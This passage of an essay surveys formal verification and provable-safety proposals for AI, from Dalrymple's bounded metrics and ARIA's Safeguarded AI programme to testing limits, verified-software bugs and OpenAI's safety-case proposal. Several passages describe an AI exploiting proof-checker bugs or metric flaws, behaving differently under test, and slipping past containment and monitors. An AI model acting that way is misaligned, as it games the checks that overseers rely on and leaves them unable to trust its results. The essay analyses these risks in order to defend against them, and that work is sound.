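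One of their eight examples concerns machines that make DNA to order. The specification requires the machine to refuse any sequence that could help produce a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and to accept sequences useful for human health. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The check is whether a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. If the bound is one in a million, and the model can only place a sequence's risk between one in ten million and one in a hundred thousand, the machine has to refuse the order.

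*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says this example would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much easier version, a synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. With a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the specification is short and the model needs no biology. The proof then doesn't cover a pathogen nobody has listed, or a customer who orders harmless-looking pieces from several companies and joins them.

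### Provably safe machines and bounded goals

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the paper's authors, had made a stronger case in 2023. They argued that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so people should write down what an AI must never do and refuse to run any system without a proof that it complies. In their scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to release a virus, and such proofs would block the attack at every stage, from the design software and the chips it runs on to the DNA synthesizer and the drones.

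Tegmark and Omohundro's plan starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. According to Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, engineers would first build simple sensors, memory devices and processors with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications. They would then combine these parts into larger machines, using the proofs for the parts to build proofs for the machines. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary verified software where possible, for instance by extracting code from a trained network, as MIPS did for small networks.

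"Provably impossible" always means impossible if the proof's model of the world is right. Intelligence can't overcome the proof, but an intelligent system may be very good at finding where the model is wrong. Even Thompson's search, which had no intelligence, used physical properties of a chip that no logic diagram included.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple also recommends giving a powerful optimizer a metric with an upper and a lower limit, or even one that only records whether a catastrophe happened, so that less depends on containing the optimizer. Once a plan reaches the upper limit, pushing further can't raise its score.

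He would also apply the metric to whole trajectories, meaning everything the system does and everything that results, instead of only the final state. A schedule that overdoses a patient on day 3 and lets them recover by day 30 gets a perfect score on a metric that covers only day 30.

Even a yes-or-no metric causes trouble if the optimizer maximizes the probability of a yes, because in an uncertain world more power nearly always raises that probability a little. Locking the patient in a ward, for example, makes it slightly more likely that they take every dose. Dalrymple therefore suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%. A plan that reaches 98% without locking the patient in then scores as well as one that reaches 99.9% by force.

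A cap doesn't stop the optimizer from choosing the forceful plan if it finds that plan first, so he would add a penalty for changing the world from how it would have gone without powerful AI. But the penalty may reward the system for controlling people so that they behave exactly as predicted. He would therefore have the model leave human decisions largely open, as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. He expects that leaving people alone would then be the best way to limit the largest possible change. He would also have the system shut down after a fixed time, which leaves less time for accumulated power to be useful.

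### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Critics of this programme first question its world model. Formal proofs apply to symbols, and we have no complete set of rules for the parts of the world that matter most. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check a computer design for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain design errors for every permitted input, but it didn't show that the rover would land safely, or even that no transistor would fail during the descent. Developers of self-driving cars also use formal methods, but no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

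Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a bacterium with a deliberately minimal set of genes, which was a considerable achievement. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, a simulation would have to cover trillions of human cells over months or years.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. But ε has to be estimated, usually through the kind of testing that the proof was supposed to improve on.

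Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deriving models from physics, whose best theories seem to be completely accurate for the conditions AI systems operate in. That would rule out errors in the laws. But engineers predict how a drug or a fluid behaves using approximations for each situation, rather than the laws of particle physics. They fit many of these approximations to experiments, so proofs that rely on them inherit the experiments' errors. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that doing better would take immense computation, and hope to manage it by building large models out of smaller ones.

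They also reply that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately, so a verifier could have an accurate model too. This is plausible for deliberate plans, but it doesn't help with accidents, since a system with a poor model of the human body can easily kill someone. It also doesn't follow that people could read and audit the dangerous AI's model.

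Their most general reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. They say that if no model is good enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably no other method can ensure that it does. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write models, but it doesn't make any particular model accurate enough to support a guarantee.

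### Missing measurements

Even a perfect model needs the initial state of the world as an input. In 2024, scientists at Google and their collaborators published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained about 57,000 cells, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a small part of the map for errors.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics, so people have to infer those facts from observations and allow for what they don't know.

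Over-approximation helps more here than the brain map example would lead one to expect. The dosing proof needed only a patient's weight and an upper limit on the half-life, not a map of the patient's cells. The proof worked because the harm depended on one quantity that rises and falls in a simple way. Nobody knows of a similarly short list of measurements for the harm a new virus might do.

Measurements can also continue after the system starts. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching to a simpler backup if they appear. This helps only if those signs appear before the harm does. The hospital could test the patient's blood before each dose and withhold the medicine if the level is higher than the model allows. For a self-driving car, the backup has to bring the car to a safe state, because turning off the controller at speed would be dangerous.

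### Stating what counts as harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. It uses a causal model, which is a set of equations for how some events determine others, and gives every outcome a value from 0 to 1. The default is the value people would normally expect in that situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

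Suppose a patient's default outcome has a value of 0.7 and the right dose leads to 0.9. An overdose that leads to 0.3 is harmful, but a weak dose that leads to 0.75 is not, even though the right dose would have been better for the patient. If the default were 0.8, the weak dose would be harmful too. The definition is exact, but most of the disagreement about what counts as harm becomes disagreement about which default to choose and how to value the outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model a challenge, "to put it mildly".

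Some harms are much harder to define than an overdose. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot can't predict where its answer will be used. In the comments on *A list of core AI safety problems*, one reader gives the example of AI-driven persuasion so effective that it leaves people practically insane, and doubts that anyone could specify this harm without first working out what people value or what counts as good reasoning.

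Dalrymple replies that his system would never have to judge such arguments, because it would accept only arguments that a plan meets a specification people had already written. Its model would also treat human behaviour as largely unknown, which should steer the search away from plans that rely on propaganda. Someone could still misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how people respond to language. The reader then asks how the system could do anything useful without side effects on people's lives, and how it would measure those effects. Dalrymple's list doesn't give a definition precise enough to settle this.

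Leaving human behaviour open can also make a proof impossible. If the model allows patients to do anything, they can swallow a month's tablets at once, and no schedule is provably safe. One solution is to change the system instead of the model. A locked dispenser that releases one dose a day keeps patients below the limit without anyone having to predict what they will do, provided that they can't save up tablets or get more elsewhere. Supporters of provable safety likewise prefer to design systems that are easy to verify.

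Specifications can also be narrower than "no harm". Dalrymple would start with the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people can sometimes specify a whole system when they can't specify its parts. Nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly easy to formalize. Proving that the car doesn't still requires a model of how often the camera misses people.

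### Whether the proof describes this machine

Anyone with a trustworthy checker can verify a mathematical proof, no matter who wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that safety proofs can be checked the same way, so that rival companies or countries would need little trust in one another. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which succeeded partly because each side could verify what the other was doing.

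Critics object that a correct proof about a DNA synthesizer doesn't show that the synthesizer on the bench matches the one described in the proof. The real machine may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it. The comparison with nuclear treaties partly supports the critics, because verifying those treaties relies heavily on site inspections.

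Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering. A chip might hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which program it is running. If anyone opens the chip, it erases the key and can no longer sign. A remote user could then check which program is running. This wouldn't protect the user from a manufacturer who built the chip wrongly, so someone still has to inspect the factory or a sample of its chips.

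In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists open problems for a British research programme on safety proofs. One is how to give people who didn't produce a proof good reason to trust that it applies to the system in question. She points to existing work on supply-chain security and on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a claim is true without revealing the private information behind it, but thinks both need further work before they fit this problem.

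### Certificates for uncertain worlds

Some of the replies to critics rely on probabilistic bounds, and researchers have methods for proving these even when the model is incomplete. One method, *interval MDP abstraction*, divides the world's possible states into a finite number of regions and gives a range for the probability of moving from one region to another. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions whose results involve chance. Dalrymple recommends this method in the discussion below his list.

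Suppose the level of medicine in a patient's body is normal, high or dangerous. A normal level has a 1% to 3% chance of becoming high by the next day. A high level has a 0 to 10% chance of becoming dangerous by the next day, and otherwise returns to normal. Using the highest probability in each range, a patient who starts at a normal level has at most a 0.3% risk of reaching a dangerous level within two days, and at most about 8.1% within 30 days. If better measurements reduce the 10% to 1%, the 30-day bound falls to about 0.8%. These bounds are valid as long as the ranges hold for every patient at each level.

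Another reader objects that real systems have far too many states for this, and that merging them into regions loses precision. Dalrymple agrees that tighter bounds take more computing time, but says the bounds can be sound even for a model with infinitely many states. If a bound is too loose to justify a plan, nobody runs the plan. The project then fails to produce anything useful, which is much better than producing something dangerous. He doesn't expect existing methods to scale well, and thinks the hard part is developing a good language for combining models.

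A *supermartingale certificate* avoids listing the states. It is a function V that is at least 0 in every state and at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next, then the probability of *ever* reaching an unsafe state is at most V's value at the start. This is because, if we stop the process as soon as it becomes unsafe, the expected value of V is still no higher than it was at the start. V is at least 1 in every run that became unsafe, so the probability of those runs can't exceed that expected value.

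Take a machine whose temperature rises by one degree each minute with probability p and otherwise falls by one degree. It fails at 10 degrees above normal. Let V = 2^(k − 10), where k is the number of degrees above normal. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so the expected value of V after one minute is

2p × V + (1 − p)/2 × V = (1/2 + 3p/2) × V.

This is no more than V whenever p is at most 1/3. A machine that starts at its normal temperature therefore has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing, no matter how long it runs. This guarantee depends on the value of p, which someone has to measure. If p is really 1/2, the certificate is invalid and the machine is certain to overheat eventually.

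For complicated systems, people can train a neural network to serve as V and then check that it meets the conditions. Ammann explains that such a certificate may be very hard to find but much easier to check, so untrusted AI can do the searching while the trusted checker stays small. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham, and on world models built from "event structures", which describe how events depend on or exclude one another, at the University of Bristol. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers on combining certificates for the parts of a system, where each part's certificate may depend on guarantees about the others. Large models will need a method like this, because nobody can check a system such as a power grid all at once.

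### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is funding the largest test of these ideas described here. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to finish at the end of 2027, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI's output through only if it came with a proof, and successful demonstrations would help build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only this way.

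The plan has changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. Ordinary AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that work went instead to the tools for writing models and specifications and checking proofs.

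ARIA then cancelled the second funding round for applications that control physical systems and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. Her revised plan of May 2026 attributes the changes to the pace of AI progress and the fading prospect of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems.

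The new focus suits the critics' view of where proofs work best, though neither reason for it is that world models turned out to be impossible. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A firewall's specification concerns which messages get through, and its world model mostly describes computers. An earlier American programme showed that verified components, including some in a crewed helicopter, could withstand prolonged attacks by expert testers. ARIA hopes AI will make such proofs much cheaper.

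Proving that a firewall resists attack requires a description of the firewall and the messages it may receive. Proving that a program never harms any other system is harder, because it would require a description of every system the program might affect, including faults nobody has discovered yet.

The results ARIA highlights from the physical side are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. In May 2026 ARIA had fully funded the tools but had not yet allocated all the money for applications. ARIA then invited teams to build and verify security-critical components, or to attack them, and has since opened rolling funding for the building work.

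Ammann writes that as AI makes proof search easier, trust in a proof depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine carefully. Part of her programme therefore develops ways for AI to help, such as by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. If an AI suggests that a drug's half-life is at most 8 hours, a verifier can prove what follows from that figure, but a doctor still needs evidence that it holds for the hospital's patients.

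Dalrymple has become less hopeful about timing. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports that, while still programme director, he told *The Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time given the economic pressure. He said the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. Verified firewalls fit that aim because they can limit the damage an AI system does even if nobody has proved anything about the system itself.

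## Formal proof compared with informal reassurance

People trust most software because it looks right, it has passed tests, or an expert has argued that it is correct. One famous binary search program had all three kinds of support and was still wrong. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley published a version in his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, with an argument that it was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that both versions had the same bug, which had been in Java for about nine years.

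The program finds the middle by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. A 32-bit whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so if the positions are 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum wraps round to a negative number and the program crashes. Nobody had tested it on a list that long, and Bentley's argument treated positions as whole numbers with no upper limit. Attempting a machine-checked proof would have exposed the error at the addition, but only if the proof modelled 32-bit arithmetic instead of making Bentley's assumption.

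### What failure-free tests can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This equals 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. If a heating controller has run for 300 evenings without an accident, the upper bound on the chance of an accident is about 1% an evening.

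A common requirement for flight-critical aircraft components is a failure probability of at most 10^−9 on a ten-hour flight, or 10^−10 per hour. To establish that rate at 95% confidence, engineers would need to test a component for 30 billion hours, or about 3.4 million years, without a failure. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids this problem. One of the two shortcuts they considered is the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers fix each bug. They showed that it still requires too much testing.

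The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and run them together. If two versions each fail independently in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour with probability 10^−10. But if both teams misread the same sentence in the requirements, and the mistake makes both versions fail once in 10 million hours, the pair fails a thousand times as often as the calculation predicts. Ruling this out by experiment would take about as long as testing the pair directly. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test inputs, and more than one version failed on 1,255 of those inputs.

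Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest levels of reliability. In a 1993 article, he and Lorenzo Strigini gave the rule of thumb that if the only evidence is t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is about even. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

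Any claim of 10^−9 must therefore rest mostly on something other than failure-free operation. Formal proof is one option, but Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that it is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it.

### Tests on a candidate that an optimizer chose

The 3/n rule also assumes that nobody used the trials to choose the system. Suppose an optimizer produces 20 versions of a controller, each of which fails on 10% of evenings. It tests each version on 30 evenings and keeps one with no failures. A single version passes with probability 0.9^30, or about 4%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 58%, and with 100 versions it is almost 99%. Engineers who see only the chosen version's record would wrongly conclude that its failure rate is below 10%.

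Fresh trials fix this problem. If the engineers test the winner on 30 new evenings, it has a 96% chance of failing at least once. But if they feed those results back to the optimizer, the new trials become part of the selection too.

Testing random candidates before the search has a different fault. It estimates how often a random plan is dangerous, but the plan used will be the one the search picks. If 1,000 random heating plans cause no accident, the 3/n rule gives a correct upper bound of 0.3% on the share of dangerous plans. Yet argmax always picked one of the 100 plans, out of a million, that held a flame under the thermometer.

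Engineers can avoid this by testing the whole search in many randomly chosen houses. The bound then applies to future houses of the same kind, as long as the search stays the same. It no longer holds if someone gives the optimizer a faster computer, adds a new heater to the domain, or installs a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

A domain proof has none of these difficulties, because it covers every candidate.

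### The chance that the argument is flawed

Experts often reach very low probabilities by argument instead of by counting failures. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is really the probability of the outcome *given that the argument is sound*. The theory may be wrong, the model of the problem may leave something out, or somebody may have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the harmful outcome and A means that the argument is sound, then

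P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 10^−9, has a 10^−3 chance of a flaw, and would leave a risk of 10^−2 if it were flawed. The total is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−2 × 10^−3 ≈ 10^−5.

This total is ten thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the expert's figure from 10^−9 to 10^−12 would barely change the total.

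Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists published no probability for this, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^−40 in a talk at Oxford. If the safety argument has only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument means only a one in a billion chance of disaster, the chance of disaster from a flawed argument is 10^−18. That is still 10^22 times as large as Mangano's figure.

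This makes the number 10^−40 untrustworthy, but it gives us little reason to fear the collider. The collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, so P(X | not A) may also be tiny. It can be estimated from separate evidence, such as the cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's beams that have hit the Earth for billions of years. A second argument helps most when it wouldn't share the first one's mistakes. If two arguments each have a 10^−3 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 10^−6 if the flaws are independent, but 10^−3 if the only possible flaw is an assumption they share.

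A machine-checked proof changes some of the terms in the sum. The figures below, which are invented, split the 10^−3 chance of a flaw into three parts.

| Possible flaw | Informal argument | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| A step in the reasoning is wrong | 6 × 10^−4 | 10^−6 |
| The specification omits the harm | 2 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−4 |
| The model of the world is wrong | 2 × 10^−4 | 2 × 10^−4 |
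| Any of these | 10^−3 | about 4 × 10^−4 |

If a flaw still carries a 10^−2 risk, the total risk falls from 10^−5 to about 4 × 10^−6. This is a useful improvement, but the total is still far above 10^−9. The figures may understate the proof's benefit, because people writing a formal specification have to state what they mean, and often notice omissions as they do.

An optimizer makes the second term much larger. The 10^−2 applies only when a flaw does harm by bad luck. If the metric rewards whatever the flaw lets through, a strong enough search will find it, and the risk given a flaw is close to 1. The totals become 10^−3 for the informal argument and 4 × 10^−4 for the proof.

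### The record of verified software

Researchers have searched verified systems for bugs, so we partly know how often proofs fail in practice. The largest comparison concerns compilers, which translate programs into machine code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs whose results the language standard fixes exactly. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so any disagreement exposed an error in at least one compiler. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

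One of the compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code does what the source program says. Csmith found bugs there too, but outside the proof. The first stage of the compiler was unverified at the time and mistranslated some programs. In another case CompCert wrote a number too large for its 16-bit field in an instruction, because its formal description of the processor didn't mention the limit. Once the developers had fixed the faults, about six years of processor time turned up no further wrong code, and Yang and colleagues could say this of no other compiler they tested. (That is still a test result, so it is subject to the limits on testing, and Csmith writes only certain kinds of program.)

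Proofs also find bugs that testing misses. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, reported in 2009 that testing had found 16 defects and that the proof then found another 144. They also stated that the proof assumed the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. A further proof shows that programs running on seL4 can't read one another's data without permission, but it does not cover leaks through timing. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, showed how much data ordinary processors leak that way.

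Formal verification looks less reliable in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the program sent its messages by a method that allows duplicates. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, the part of a distributed system that is notoriously hard to get right.

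A proof that a neural network is robust can fail in practice because of rounding error. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 because there is no room for the last digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, although the answer would be 1 if the subtraction came first. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors against a verifier that was supposed to be exact. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they searched nearby for images where rounding changed the answer, and found some that the network misclassified despite the proof.

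Random images would almost never have landed on such a narrow gap, but an optimizer whose metric rewards a changed answer would search for it, as Jia and Rinard did.

Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, define reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a response before its deadline. By that definition, AI planning software with no bugs may still fail, for instance because its search takes too long. A proof that every returned plan is safe isn't enough if safety also requires a plan to arrive in time.

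### How far to trust the proof checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can be wrong. The usual defence is to keep the trusted part small. In Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), two widely used systems, complex tools help people construct proofs, but a small core called the kernel checks every step at the end. A bug in the tools can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is wrong too.

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues (2020) reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq's kernel. Sozeau's team responded by writing a checker for most of Coq's logic and proving it correct in Coq. The proof has to assume that this logic is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

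Automatic solvers such as Z3, which K2 used to compare Linux kernel programs, are much larger than proof-assistant kernels. In a year of random testing that ended in September 2020, Dominik Winterer and colleagues found more than 800 confirmed bugs in Z3 and another solver, including many that produced wrong verdicts. Some solvers now write out a proof for a smaller program to check, so people have to trust less code.

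A kernel bug is a minor worry for a mathematician who believes a theorem and wants it checked, because the proof would have to trigger the bug by accident at exactly the step where the proof was wrong. But an AI rewarded for every accepted proof may well exploit the bug if that is easier than proving the theorem. Running a second, separately written checker makes this harder, but the two checkers can still share bugs. Knight and Leveson found that 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

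### Whether anyone can prove a program correct

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program verification was a mistake in principle. In their view, mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used the result in other work, not merely because a written proof exists. Many published proofs turn out to be wrong, and this process finds the ones that matter. But a proof about a real program is so long and dull that nobody will read or discuss it. Programs also change constantly, and a small change may require a new proof.

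The main reply is that people no longer have to read the proof. They have to read the statement of the theorem and trust the proof checker's kernel, which does go through a social process, since thousands of people use it and some try to break it. The objection still applies to specifications. Hardly anyone outside a project reads its specification, and three of the 16 bugs Fonseca found were in specifications. Verifying software again after a change has been slow, and Agni took weeks on a new version of Linux, but automated proof search is making this faster.

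James Fetzer made a more philosophical objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that deduction cannot establish what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. He concluded that verification can never guarantee how a program performs.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal calling the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. They complained that Fetzer was attacking a claim nobody in the field made, since everyone knew that a proof covers a model of the machine. Fetzer was right about the logic, and evolved circuits that use stray electromagnetic coupling illustrate the point. But the same reasoning applies to bridges, and engineers can still calculate whether a bridge will stand, with some risk that the steel is worse than modeled.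 The sum from Ord and colleagues includes that risk. Fetzer's argument does rule out a proof that makes the risk exactly zero.

### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often use a kind of argument that falls between testing and proof. For example, they can estimate how many twin primes there are, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near n is prime with a probability of roughly 1 in ln n. If the two members of a pair were prime independently, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million. But if n is odd then so is n + 2, which makes a pair more likely, while their remainders on division by 3 make it somewhat less likely. Correcting for all such links raises the estimate to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. Yet nobody has proved even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

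In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu ask for an exact theory of informal reasoning. They want an algorithm that takes a quantity and a list of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It would presume that things are unrelated until an argument shows a connection, and then revise its guess. A new argument can overturn one of these estimates, but not a proof. They didn't find an algorithm that meets all their requirements.

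An informal argument could work for AI where a proof is hopeless. Suppose a network makes 10,000 small errors, each of at most 0.01 in either direction. The total error could reach 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless someone can rule it out. If the errors average zero and are independent, the total typically stays around 1 or less. The need to allow for the worst case also makes compact proofs weak for large networks.

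One proposed use of the heuristic programme is estimating the probability of rare failures. A sample of 65,000 random inputs has about a 94% chance of missing an output that occurs once in a million. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate such probabilities for small language models. One approach fits a simple distribution to the network's internal activity and uses it to calculate how often the rare output would occur. The other, importance sampling, picks inputs likely to produce the output and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This is awkward for the heuristic programme, because importance sampling is a more refined form of testing and needs much less of an explanation of the network.

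The presumption of independence is reasonable for errors that nobody arranged, but selection can break it. If an optimizer picks the input and the metric rewards a large total error, the optimizer will pick an input where all 10,000 errors point the same way. A heuristic estimate made before the search must somehow account for the search, and may be wrong by any amount if it doesn't. A proven bound of 100 would still hold after the same search.

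### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries usually combine several kinds of evidence in one document, called a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers start with a claim such as "the reactor will not overheat", break it into smaller claims, and support each with tests, calculations, inspections or proofs. A domain proof could support one of these claims, but they would also have to argue that the proof describes the real machine.

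Presenting an argument as a safety case doesn't make it a good argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open.

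In September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for training AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover neither internal nor public deployment.

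The argument would have three technical parts:

- *Alignment training:* developers remove faulty tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognizes that it is being tested.
- *Containment:* they isolate the model from outside systems and have teams attack the isolation to find gaps.
- *Monitoring:* software watches for misaligned actions and alerts a person, and the run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

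According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

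In terms of Ord and colleagues' sum, the dissent report is meant to lower the chance of a flaw, and the three layers are meant to lower the harm a flaw would do. If each layer failed independently in 1% of dangerous situations, all three would fail together in one in a million. But a model clever enough to get through the containment may also be able to avoid the monitor, and a failure to train it to be honest affects both of those layers. Nobody can confirm a joint failure rate as low as one in a million by waiting for accidents, for the reason Butler and Finelli give.

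The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. Safety cases are better than a general assurance that the developers have been careful, but they don't provide a guarantee like K2's, because nobody can say exactly what would violate most of their claims, let alone check for a violation.

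### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model that had worked on about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalization in Lean, which lets a machine check the proof. The others had only a written argument, and OpenAI warned that they might contain errors.

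The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

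Lean's kernel catches a wrong sign that a tired reader would miss. An attempt to formalize the whole argument in Lean would have failed at that line, before anyone built two more papers on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done roughly that in August, when it released ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files for all ten contained no "sorry", which marks an unproved step.

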